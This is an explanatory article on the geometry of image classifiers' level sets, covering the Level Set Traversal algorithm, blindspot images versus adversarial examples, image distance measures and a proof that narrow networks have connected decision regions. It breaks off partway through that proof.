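# Why the level sets of image classifiers reach images that people see as another class

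## What is a level set of an image classifier, and what would people expect it to contain?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as goose, Scottish terrier and cleaver. A level set of a class contains every picture that gets a particular score for that class. Some pictures with very high goose scores look like dogs, though people would expect them all to look like geese, because classifiers give high goose scores to photographs of geese.

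Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, changed a photograph of a goose in small steps towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier, using an algorithm that chose each step to keep the classifier's goose score high. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. According to their slides for the same work, *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, the network scored the original goose photograph 0.997 for "goose" and 0 for "Scottish terrier", and the original terrier photograph 0 and 1.0. Yet the goose score stayed very high for every picture along the way, including the last, which plainly shows a dog. They ran the algorithm on every pair of five images from different classes (the goose, the terrier, a meerkat, an academic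 gown and a cleaver), and each time the result was almost indistinguishable from the target picture.

### Images as points, scores as heights

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, called image space. Nearly all the images in this space look like television static. The 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten classes, are points in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Below, d stands for the number of dimensions.

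For each point x the network computes one raw score per class, z₁ to z_N, and a final step called softmax turns these into confidences:

fⱼ(x) = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

Each confidence lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. The list of classes has no entry for "none of these", so the network must divide that total among the listed classes for every input, even static. With 1,000 classes, an even split gives each class 0.001.

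Balasubramanian and colleagues define two sets for a class j and a confidence p:

- the level set, L(p, j) = { x : fⱼ(x) = p }
- the superlevel set, L⁺(p, j) = { x : fⱼ(x) ≥ p }

On a walking map, the contour line at 500 metres is a level set of the height of the ground, and all the land at 500 metres or above is a superlevel set. Level sets don't have to involve classes. *On the level sets and invariance of neural tuning landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2023) uses them to describe how strongly a single neuron, in a brain or in a network, responds across image space.

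Strictly speaking, the dog-like picture is in a superlevel set of "goose", because the algorithm allows confidence to fall by up to 0.2 from that of the starting photograph, although Balasubramanian and colleagues rarely saw it fall that far. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also use superlevel sets, usually at a confidence of 0.9, and call them "perceptual manifolds".

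A class's decision region is defined more loosely than its superlevel set. It contains every image for which that class has the highest confidence, however low, and with 1,000 classes the highest confidence can be barely above 0.001. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) studies these regions and allows pixel values outside the range that a screen can show, whereas Salvatore and colleagues keep them between 0 and 1. Above a confidence of 0.5, the superlevel set of a class always lies inside its decision region, because no other class can have a higher confidence. But a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other. A decision region can be connected while the superlevel set inside it is in two pieces, just as a single mountain range can have snow on two summits but not on the pass between them.

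### Connected, convex, star-like

A set is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. The letter C is connected, unlike a pair of islands. Convexity is a much stricter condition, requiring the straight line between any two points to stay inside the set, as it does in a disc. A set is star-like if it contains at least one centre point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside. A starfish is star-like because straight lines from its middle reach the tip of every arm without leaving it, but it isn't convex, because the straight line from one tip to the next passes outside it. The letter C has no such centre, so it isn't star-like. Every convex set is star-like and every star-like set is connected, but the converses are false.

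The straight line between two images x₁ and x₂ is a cross-fade from one picture to the other, made up of the mixtures λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ with λ between 0 and 1. If the superlevel set for "goose" were convex, any cross-fade between two pictures with high goose confidence would keep that confidence high throughout.

Swaminathan and Akgün also test whether level sets are simply connected. In a simply connected set, every loop can shrink to a point without leaving the set. A ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring.

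### Why a large level set is no surprise

Write g(x) for the goose confidence. Its gradient ∇g is the direction in image space in which g rises fastest. Suppose a path γ(t) never leaves the level set at confidence p. Then

1. g(γ(t)) = p for every t;
2. differentiating both sides with respect to t gives ⟨∇g(γ(t)), γ′(t)⟩ = 0;
3. so the gradient is perpendicular to the direction of travel γ′(t).

This holds for every path in the level set, so the gradient is perpendicular to the set itself. In two dimensions, for example, the steepest way up a hill runs at right angles to the contour lines.

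To first order, the confidence changes along only one of d independent directions and stays constant along the other d − 1. Balasubramanian and colleagues give a lemma that a level set is a smooth surface of dimension d − 1 if g is continuously differentiable and its gradient is nowhere zero on the set (such a level set is called "regular"). The proof uses the implicit function theorem. At any point of the set, at least one partial derivative of g is nonzero, say the first. Near that point, the equation g(x) = p then determines the first coordinate as a smooth function of the other d − 1, which are free to vary. The gradient condition is needed because the gradient vanishes at places like the summit of a hill, where the contour line shrinks to a point. Networks such as ResNet-50 also have creases, where the gradient jumps, so for them the lemma holds between the creases.

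For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d − 1 is 150,527. The size of this number means very little, because a flawless classifier would also have level sets of that dimension. Even with the simplest scoring rule, a weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ of the pixel values, adding any v perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged, and there are 150,527 independent choices of v. Superlevel sets are larger still. If g is continuous and exceeds p at some image, it also exceeds p in a small ball around that image, so the set has the full dimension d. (Salvatore and colleagues use dimension in a different sense, estimating the number of directions in which such a set extends appreciably.) Balasubramanian and colleagues concede that the existence of level sets is not very significant in itself. Their significance depends on which images they contain.

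### What belongs in the goose set

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formalises what people would expect by positing a labelling oracle, in practice a group of people, that gives any image either a class or the verdict that it shows nothing on the list. The oracle can label images unlike those in any dataset, since people can recognise a goose in scenes that no one would ever photograph. A classifier that fully agreed with the oracle could have an enormous goose set, provided that everything in it looked like a goose to people. The classifier would disagree with the oracle if the set also contained images that people cannot label, such as static, or images to which people give another label, such as the dog.

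A single dog image classified as a goose would prove little, because every classifier makes mistakes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) lists an error rate of 24.7 per cent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation images, so many ordinary photographs already lie in the wrong decision region. The finding about the terrier is stranger because the network classified that photograph correctly and with full confidence, yet Balasubramanian and colleagues found an image very close to it that the network gave a high goose confidence. They found the same for every other target they chose.

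The confidences for one image add up to 1, so "goose" and "Scottish terrier" can never both exceed 0.5, and the goose and dog superlevel sets above that level have no image in common. The dog photograph has a goose confidence of 0, so it is outside the goose set, but the set passes very close to it. For the ordinary ResNet-50, Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the gap between the final image and its target over about 1,000 source images with five targets each, and found it was roughly two grey levels per pixel on a scale of 255. Somewhere within that gap, the goose confidence has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

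### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A collapse in confidence over two grey levels will remind many readers of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name. The researchers searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a class they chose, and in one figure AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or under two grey levels. This is over-sensitivity, where the network's answer changes although nothing that matters to people has changed.

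A classifier has the opposite fault, under-sensitivity, when its answer stays the same even though the picture has changed in ways that matter to people. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which changing only 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but under-sensitive networks still label it 3. They call the altered digit an invariance adversarial example, and their definition limits the size of the change. They point out that the notion would be trivial without this limit, because any picture of an 8 that the network mistakes for a 3 would count as an altered 3.

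The same image can show that a network is both over-sensitive and under-sensitive. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point with two reference images, and the goose and dog photographs can play those roles here. Call the final, dog-like image x′. The network is over-sensitive because it classifies x′ differently from the dog photograph, although the two look the same to people. It is also under-sensitive because it gives x′ the same class as the goose photograph, which looks entirely different. The choice of starting image affects what one investigates next. Starting from the dog leads one to ask how near the boundary is, while starting from the goose leads one to ask how far the region extends and whether the whole path to x′ stays inside it.

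The word "blindspot" has been used in at least three ways. Balasubramanian and colleagues use "blindspot image" for an image that looks like the target to people but that the network confidently assigns to the source class. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used "intrinsic blind spots" to mean ordinary adversarial examples. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in an unrelated sense, for a group of images, united by a concept that people understand, on which a classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of "tennis rackets without people". These are unaltered photographs and can be found without searching image space.

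### How far apart are two pictures?

To say how near two images are, we need a distance. Let r be the list of differences between the d numbers in one image and the corresponding numbers in the other. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length √(Σ rᵢ²). The root mean square error (RMSE) is the ℓ2 distance divided by √d, which makes distances comparable across image sizes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference. It is also the usual measure for a perturbation budget, the largest change that a robustness test or a training method allows. Salvatore and colleagues use the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the robust ImageNet networks that Balasubramanian and colleagues examined were trained with a budget of 4/255.

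The three can disagree badly, as a worked example for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels shows:

| Change | ℓ2 | RMSE | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by one grey level (1/255) | 1.52 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1.73 | 0.0045 | 1 |
| Final image against its target, ordinary ResNet-50 (average, Balasubramanian and colleagues) | about 3.1 | 0.008 | 0.046 |

The first two changes are about equally large in ℓ2 and RMSE, but the second is 255 times larger in ℓ∞. Swaminathan and Akgün rescale the RMSE so that the first change, which shifts every pixel by one grey level, has size exactly 1.

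None of these three numbers measures what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and then added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. Blur looks like a large change but produces only a small ℓ2 distance. Pixel distances are most useful when they are very small, because two pictures whose pixels differ by only a grey level or two will look alike to nearly anyone.

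Two other measures are designed to match human vision more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results; identical pictures score 1. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS runs both pictures through a network, normalises the activations in several layers, and adds up the weighted squared differences, so identical pictures score 0. The final images for the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.990 on SSIM and 0.002 on LPIPS against their targets, which is very close to identical by both measures.

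LPIPS and SSIM are only proxies for how similar two images look to people. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. On a score where guessing would get 50 per cent, people reached 73.9. LPIPS-style distances from three classification networks reached 67.0 to 68.9, while ℓ2 reached 63.2 and SSIM 63.1. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) adds that a high SSIM or a low LPIPS does not guarantee that the objects in a picture have survived. LPIPS has a further problem here, because it uses a classifier's features to judge what classifiers get wrong, and *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) notes that such learned measures react to changes that people cannot see. For the dog-like goose, the RMSE of two grey levels is probably the more convincing figure, together with a look at the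 pictures.

A perfect measure is out of reach because, as Tramèr and colleagues prove, building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned with people if every image is closer to all images with the same human label than to any image with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance could always label a new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

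## How are blindspot images found, and do they differ from ordinary adversarial examples?

Balasubramanian and colleagues turned the goose into a terrier with an algorithm they call Level Set Traversal (LST). It takes several hundred small steps from a source image, the goose photograph, towards a target image, the terrier photograph. At each step, it leaves out the part of the move that would change the classifier's confidence that the image is a goose. The final image differs from the terrier photograph by only about two grey levels per pixel, so it could be an ordinary adversarial example that a standard attack would have found by starting from the terrier photograph.

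### One step of Level Set Traversal

LST tracks confidence through the cross-entropy loss, which for one image x and class y is −ln f_y(x). The loss is 0 when the confidence is 1, and it rises as the confidence falls. Let x be the current picture, x_s the source, x_t the target and y the source class. Each step runs as follows:

1. Take the difference to the target, Δ = x_t − x.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
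3. Work out how much of Δ lies along g: c = (g · Δ) / ‖g‖².
4. Subtract that part and keep a small fraction η of the rest: s = η(Δ − c g).
5. Compute a small push u against g, the direction that raises the goose confidence, and let it change no pixel value by more than ε.
6. Form the new picture, x + s + u.
7. If its goose confidence is more than δ below that of the source photograph, stop and return the previous picture. Otherwise carry on from the new one, for at most m steps.

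Steps 3 and 4 use the fact that a level set is perpendicular to the gradient of the confidence. The gradient of the loss, g, points in exactly the opposite direction, so it is also perpendicular to the level set.

Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, with Δ = (0.3, 0.4) and g = (2, 0). Then c = 0.6/4 = 0.15, the part to remove is (0.3, 0), and what remains is (0, 0.4). With η = 0.01, the picture moves by (0, 0.004). In two dimensions the picture soon gets stuck, since it can only slide along a contour line until it reaches the point nearest the target. With 150,528 dimensions, removing one direction leaves 150,527 in which the picture can move. If g pointed in a random direction relative to Δ, the part to remove would typically be about 1/√150,528, or 1/388, of the length of Δ. LST can therefore move almost straight toward the target.

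Many directions of movement leave the confidence unchanged. LST always takes the one closest to the direction of the target, so it follows a single path for each pair of images.

Step 5 is needed because moving perpendicular to the gradient keeps the confidence constant only for infinitely short steps. Similarly, someone who walks around a round hill in short straight lines, each at right angles to the slope, ends every line slightly lower than it began. The push makes up for the lost confidence. It is also partly self-adjusting, because the gradient of the loss is tiny while the confidence is near 1 and grows as the confidence falls. Balasubramanian and colleagues smooth the pushes with a moving average over successive steps. They credit this smoothing with the fact that the confidence often stays high along the straight line from the source to the final image.

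The ImageNet experiments used η = 0.01, ε = 0.002 (half a grey level), δ = 0.2 and m = 400. The CIFAR-10 experiments used the same η and ε, with δ = 0.25, and stopped after 300 steps.

Earlier methods for finding under-sensitivity were harder to apply. Jacobsen and colleagues relied on a network whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its output. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the nearest training image of another class and then aligned it with the original, and the alignment alone took minutes per image. LST needs only gradients, which nearly all common vision networks provide. For networks with random or non-differentiable parts, it would need the workarounds that attackers use when such parts serve as defences.

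LST is also fairly fast. On a single RTX A5000 graphics card, 400 steps on a batch of 100 images took 101.8 seconds, or about one second per image. For comparison, Balasubramanian and colleagues timed projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly moves an image along the gradient and trims the total change back to a fixed limit. A 100-step PGD attack took 25.1 seconds on the same batch. Both methods take about a quarter of a second per step, so LST is slower only because it takes more steps.

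### Results for normally trained networks

The ImageNet averages come from about 5,000 runs per network, five for each source image, and Balasubramanian and colleagues used the same settings throughout. They then measured how close each final picture came to its target and how confident the network was along the straight line between the source and the final picture. This line is a plain cross-fade that they checked afterwards, not the path that LST took.

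The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.99 on the source photographs and 0.96 along the straight lines. Its final pictures, described above, had an RMSE of 0.008 from their targets. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, a different design that cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. LST worked nearly as well on it, with an RMSE of 0.011 (just under three grey levels), an SSIM of 0.973 and an LPIPS of 0.024. But the largest change to any single pixel value averaged 0.116, compared with 0.046 for the ResNet-50.

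DeiT-S had an average confidence of 0.85 on the source photographs but 0.94 along the lines, which are cross-fades from those photographs towards pictures of other things. The name "level set traversal" (LST) is therefore slightly misleading. The pushes can raise the network's confidence, and nothing in the algorithm brings it back down, so LST explores a superlevel set.

On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 sources and nine fixed targets, LST on an ordinary WideResNet-28 gave an RMSE of 0.020 and an average confidence of 0.985 along the lines. LST also works on adversarially trained networks, though its outputs retain more of the source image.

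Confidence can average 0.96 along a line and still dip at some points. For example, if ten of eleven evenly spaced points had a confidence of 0.99 and the other had 0.66, the average would be 0.96. In a separate test of 1,000 pairs, the ResNet-50's median confidence stayed close to 1 along the whole line, so probably most lines have no dip and a minority have a noticeable one.

### How the gap to the target closes

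The formula for a single step predicts how close LST should get. Subtract x_t from the new picture, and the remaining gap is

x_new − x_t = (1 − η)(x − x_t) − ηc g + u

If the last two terms were negligible, every step would simply multiply the gap by 1 − η, and after m steps a fraction (1 − η)^m of it would remain. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their ablation tables, which vary one setting at a time on 500 ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet-50, contain everything needed to check it. With η = 0.01, the RMSE after 100 steps was 0.141. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.366, the average gap at the start must have been about 0.141/0.366 = 0.385. That one number then predicts all the other rows:

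| η | Steps | Fraction of gap left | Predicted RMSE | Measured RMSE | Average confidence on straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.366 | (used for the fit) | 0.141 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.985 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.960 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 0.670 | 0.258 | 0.257 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 0.135 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
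| 0.02 | 100 | 0.133 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.997 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.995 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.993 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.985 |

The fit is almost exact until the gap gets very small. For most of the walk, then, LST approaches the terrier about as fast as it would if the image didn't have to stay classified as "goose".

Most of the headline RMSE of 0.008 comes from stopping the search after 400 steps. Any process that closes one per cent of the gap per step would still have an RMSE of 0.007 at that point, so the figure doesn't show that the goose region comes no closer to the terrier than two grey levels. The figure on CIFAR-10 is larger for the same reason, since LST stopped there after 300 steps, with about five per cent of the gap still open. Balasubramanian and colleagues allowed only ten steps, which leaves 90 per cent of the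 gap (0.99¹⁰), so their pictures were visibly different from the target.

The last row is the most informative about the network. With η = 0.05, 400 steps would shrink the original gap to about a billionth of its size, so any remaining gap must come from the other two terms in the formula, which keep the confidence up. The remaining RMSE is 0.004, or one grey level. This is an ℓ2 distance of 0.004 × 388, or about 1.6, over all 150,528 values, which is less than the effect of turning one black pixel white. The typical gap is probably even smaller, because the standard deviation is 0.013, three times the mean. Since a distance can't be negative, a few runs must have ended far from their targets and raised the average.

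The default setting gives a similar estimate. If the perturbation is roughly perpendicular to what remains of the original gap (0.007), their squares add, so a total of 0.008 leaves about 0.004 for the perturbation. Rounding makes this uncertain by about 0.001 either way, but both estimates suggest that a change of about one grey level per pixel is enough to make the classifier label a terrier as a goose.

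### The case for calling it an adversarial example

A perturbation of one grey level is well within the range of ordinary adversarial examples. The altered pictures that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" had a larger average distortion, 0.0065.

LST also resembles an ordinary attack in how it works. Ignore the removal of the gradient part in step 4 and the limit on the push, and a step becomes

x_new = x − εg + η(x_t − x)

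This is gradient descent, with step size ε, on the quantity

−ln f_y(x) + (η/2ε) ‖x − x_t‖²

The first term is small when the network is confident of "goose", and the second is small when the picture is close to the terrier. Attackers minimise nearly the same quantity. For example, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, altered a photograph of a revolver so that a network would classify it as "golf ball". They minimised the cross-entropy loss for "golf ball" plus penalties on the mean squared deviation from the revolver photograph and on differences between neighbouring pixels. LST is close to an attack of this kind on the terrier photograph, and differs mainly in that it starts from the goose.

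The ablations also support this view. When Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the push by setting ε to 0, the final images stayed at an average RMSE of 0.093 from their targets, more than ten times as far as with the push, probably because the confidence drifted down until it crossed the threshold δ and ended the run. A very small push, with ε at 0.0002 or a twentieth of a grey level per step, was enough to prevent this and reduce the RMSE to 0.007, although the average confidence along the straight line was somewhat lower, at 0.92. So LST reaches the target only if it includes a step that is, in effect, an adversarial attack.

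No ablation keeps the push but removes the projection in steps 3 and 4. The projection, which gives the algorithm its name, may therefore contribute little, and a simple pull towards the target plus an adversarial push might do about as well.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that any image lies very close to the region a classifier confidently assigns to each class, and they propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If they are right, every terrier photograph is within about one grey level of an image that the classifier confidently labels "goose". That image is a possible endpoint for an algorithm that moves toward the terrier while staying inside the goose region.

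It is therefore hard to see the final picture, taken by itself, as a new kind of object. If we consider only the dog-like picture and its label, the definition of an adversarial example gives no reason to exclude it.

Even without a push, however, the runs covered about three-quarters of the distance on average, ending with an average RMSE of 0.093 compared with the original gap of 0.385, and the confidence never fell by more than 0.2. A picture that is three-quarters terrier and one-quarter goose is much less impressive than a clean terrier, and people might disagree about what to call it. But the network was still highly confident that it showed a goose, although no step of the algorithm had tried to raise that confidence. These pictures aren't quite plain cross-fades, because the projection still adapts them to the network by preserving any part of the source that lies along the gradient.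 The adversarial push seems to matter mainly for the last quarter of the distance. Whatever keeps the confidence high before that looks more like ordinary under-sensitivity.

### Adversarial examples and the line back to a real photograph

Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that blindspot images differ from ordinary adversarial examples because LST produces a path as well as a final image. An ordinary attack that starts from the terrier finds a nearby image that the classifier labels "goose", but it doesn't show whether that image lies in the same region of image space as photographs of real geese or in a small, separate pocket.

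They tested this on 1,000 pairs of images with the ordinary ResNet-50, using two kinds of attack. In the running example, this meant applying a perturbation of limited size to the terrier photograph so that the network classified it as a goose. They then measured the goose confidence along the straight line from the perturbed terrier to the real goose photograph.

The first was a standard targeted attack, which minimises the loss for the wrong class. The second was the feature-level attack that Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). It ignores the label and perturbs the terrier image until the activations in a chosen hidden layer match those of the goose photograph. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), when Sabour and colleagues converted the hidden activations of their perturbed images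 back into pictures, the results resembled the image whose activations they had copied. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that attackers often match the features just before the network's final layer.

The goose confidence was high at both ends of the line, but the median fell close to zero in between. For individual pairs, the fall was often sharp and erratic, with almost no confidence in "goose" over a sizeable stretch. Along the LST lines, the median stayed near 1 throughout. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks alone are not enough to study the structure of level sets, and describe the attacks as "disconnected".

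This large difference counts against the simplest version of the deflationary reading, in which LST's output is just an ordinary adversarial example of the terrier. Most adversarial examples evidently lack the property that LST's outputs have. It is less clear how much we can learn about the network from this property.

### Is the comparison fair?

The standard attack searches near the terrier for an image that the network classifies as a goose. It does not use the goose photograph or check any images in between. LST starts at the goose photograph, checks the network's confidence at every step, and smooths its changes to the image in a way that favours straight lines. It should therefore do better on a test of the straight line.

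Vrabel and colleagues measured how much the loss rises along the straight line between two real photographs of the same class, which is a useful baseline. They used GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, and 5,000 such pairs, five for each class. For comparison, they took 5,000 pairs of one real photograph and one adversarial example with the same predicted class. For each pair, they subtracted the higher of the losses at the two ends from the highest loss on the line. The median difference was 0.47 for two real photographs and 5.30 for a real photograph and an adversarial example.

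The loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence, so these numbers convert directly into confidence ratios. For the median pair of real photographs, the confidence at the lowest point was e^(−0.47), or about 63 per cent, of the confidence at the less confident end. For the median pair with an adversarial example, it was about half of one per cent. So the valley that Balasubramanian and colleagues found is real, and a second group saw it on another network. But the line between two real photographs of the same class, such as two golf balls, is not usually perfectly level either. If ResNet-50 behaves like GoogLeNet, then a goose photograph has a smoother line to its dog-like blindspot image than to a typical photograph of another goose. This is because LST has optimised the blindspot image but not the other photograph. It can hardly be because the network treats the dog as more like a goose.

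Vrabel and colleagues also tried optimising the route. They found the point B where the loss was highest on the straight line between the two ends, A and C. They then adjusted B to lower the loss, moving it only at right angles to the line and penalising large moves. The adjusted point, B′, was nearly indistinguishable from B by eye. The largest change to any pixel was between 1 and 5 per cent of the picture's largest pixel value. For two real photographs of a jackfruit, the bent route from A to B′ to C kept the loss below 0.001, which corresponds to a confidence above 0.999.

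One bend was not enough to connect the ordinary adversarial example, a revolver that the network classified as a golf ball, to a photograph of a real golf ball. New barriers appeared on both halves of the path. Vrabel and colleagues avoided these by repeating the procedure on each half, which produced a connecting path with more bends. They suggest that adversarial examples lie nearer the edge of the class's region because they come from images of another class, and that this weakens their connections to real examples.

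So "disconnected" is too strong a word for standard adversarial examples. The evidence shows only that the straight line between the two images leaves the level set, and a curved path might stay inside it.

Feature-level attacks needn't always fail this test either, and there is a case in which one can prove that the line stays level. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, studied images that produce the same activations in some layer although they look different. Their argument uses the ReLU, a very common kind of unit that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a photograph and the first hidden layer:

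- Units with a positive input must keep exactly that input. Each such unit imposes one linear equation on the pixels.
- Units with a negative input only have to stay at or below zero. Each such unit imposes one linear inequality.

The images that meet all these conditions form a convex set. If N₊ units have positive inputs and N₊ is smaller than d, the set has dimension at least d − N₊. The set includes the original photograph, so the straight line from any other image in the set to the original stays inside it. The first layer's output is constant along this line, so the confidence is constant too.

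Li and colleagues studied a small network for handwritten digits with 256 units in its first hidden layer. Starting from a digit that wasn't a 7, they searched for images whose first-layer activations matched those of a 7. They found five, all plainly not 7s, and drew 2,000 random mixtures of them. The network classified every mixture as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. On ImageNet, they matched activations at a much later layer of VGG-16, an older network. It assigned the intended class to all 2,000 mixtures from each region they found, with average confidences between 0.963 and 0.996.

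The proof about the straight line back to the original doesn't carry over to later layers. For a later layer, the convex set lies in the space of the previous layer's activations, and the earlier layers generally bend a straight line between two pictures. This may be why matching the features just before the final layer had so little effect along the line in the test by Balasubramanian and colleagues. Matching two pictures' features near the end of the network puts few constraints on what happens between them.

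### Why the straight line is less surprising than it looks

Balasubramanian and colleagues call it surprising that the classifier's confidence stays high along the straight line from the source image to the final one, since the path LST follows may be curved. But the rate at which the gap between the images shrinks suggests that the path is nearly straight. If each step closes one per cent of the remaining gap and does little else, every image along the way is a blend of goose and terrier plus a faint pattern. The blend is half terrier at step 69 and 95 per cent terrier by step 300.

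The final picture after 400 steps is therefore about 1.8 per cent goose, 98.2 per cent terrier, and a pattern r with an RMSE of about one grey level. On the straight line back to the source, the picture at a fraction α of the way from the goose is

(1 − 0.982α) x_s + 0.982α x_t + αr

This straight line is another cross-fade, in which the pattern fades in along with the terrier. LST has already passed through very similar images and checked that the network was confident about each one. The network is much more likely to stay confident along a straight line that keeps close to a high-confidence path than along one through images that no one has checked.

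The line from a standard adversarial example has nearly the same formula, with the network's "goose" at the end made up of the terrier and some other faint pattern r′:

(1 − α) x_s + α x_t + αr′

A person would see the same goose dissolve into the same terrier in both sequences, which differ only in their faint patterns. The comparison over 1,000 pairs therefore shows only that some faint patterns keep the confidence high for the whole cross-fade, while the patterns that a standard attack finds keep it high only near the end. A fairer comparison for LST would be an attack that chose one pattern to work at many points of the cross-fade at once. The bent routes that Vrabel and colleagues found come close to this, since each bend adds a faint pattern that fades in and out along the line.

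It is still somewhat surprising that the final pattern works for the earlier mixtures. Being close to a picture that the network classifies confidently guarantees nothing when changing each pixel by one grey level can switch the network's answer from goose to terrier. The final pattern also differs from the one LST used in the middle of the walk. At each step, the pull towards the target erases one per cent of any earlier push, except for whatever part still lies along the gradient, so a push from the halfway point may have largely disappeared by step 400. The final pattern probably comes mostly from the last hundred steps or so, when the picture was already almost all terrier.

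Balasubramanian and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A ReLU network divides image space into many pieces and is linear on each. On any one piece, the changes that leave a raw class score unchanged form a flat space of d − 1 dimensions. If the straight line crosses n pieces, the n spaces typically share d − n dimensions. If n is well below d = 150,528, many directions remain that leave the score unchanged on every piece the line crosses. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that a single pattern could work for a whole cross-fade. The argument holds only if n is small, and it covers only the pieces that the line crosses.

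The goose confidence also collapses if the line is continued even slightly beyond the final picture. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this "extremality" and list it as a property of the path. It is partly to be expected. The source and target are about 0.385 apart in RMSE, so going two per cent too far moves the picture by 0.0077. That is nearly the whole distance between the final picture and the terrier photograph, and the goose confidence has to collapse within that distance anyway.

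Vrabel and colleagues used this difference in lines to build a detector for adversarial examples. The detector compares each incoming picture with a stored reference photograph of the class that the network predicts. It records the loss along the straight line between the two and passes this curve, together with the network's raw scores, to a second classifier. On CIFAR-10 it was right 93.7 per cent of the time for the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest, and 91.4 per cent for DeepFool, another advanced attack, ahead of all the other detectors in the comparison. Its accuracy was only 69.8 per cent for a simple one-step attack, which lowers the confidence in the right class without aiming at any particular wrong one. A blindspot image would probably be harder to detect. If an attacker ran LST with the stored reference photograph as the source, the loss along the line between them would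 in most cases be nearly flat, flatter than between many pairs of genuine photographs, so the detector would have little useful information except the raw scores.

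## Is the region for one class a single connected piece?

The decision region of a class is probably one connected piece, or at least has one main piece that contains nearly every image anyone has examined. Researchers have found a path within the region between every pair of same-label images they have reported on. No one has proved that the region is connected for a network like ResNet-50, but there is a proof for narrower networks with slightly different units, whatever those networks have learned.

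### A proof for narrow networks

The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region of a network is connected if the network meets three conditions:

- No hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, so none is wider than the input.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, meaning that it discards no more information than its shape forces it to.
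- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value.

An ordinary ReLU fails the last condition because it turns all negative inputs into zero. The leaky ReLU meets it because it multiplies negative inputs by a small number, such as 0.1. The rank condition hardly matters in practice because the randomness in training makes an exact loss of rank very unlikely.

The proof works backwards from the output:

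1. Start in the space whose coordinates are the activations of the last hidden layer. Each raw class score is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, so "goose" outscores "Scottish terrier" on one side of a flat boundary, and the same goes for every other rival. The goose region is the overlap of all these half-spaces. It is convex and therefore connected.
2. Undo the activation function. Under the third condition it has a continuous inverse, and a continuous map cannot tear a connected set apart.
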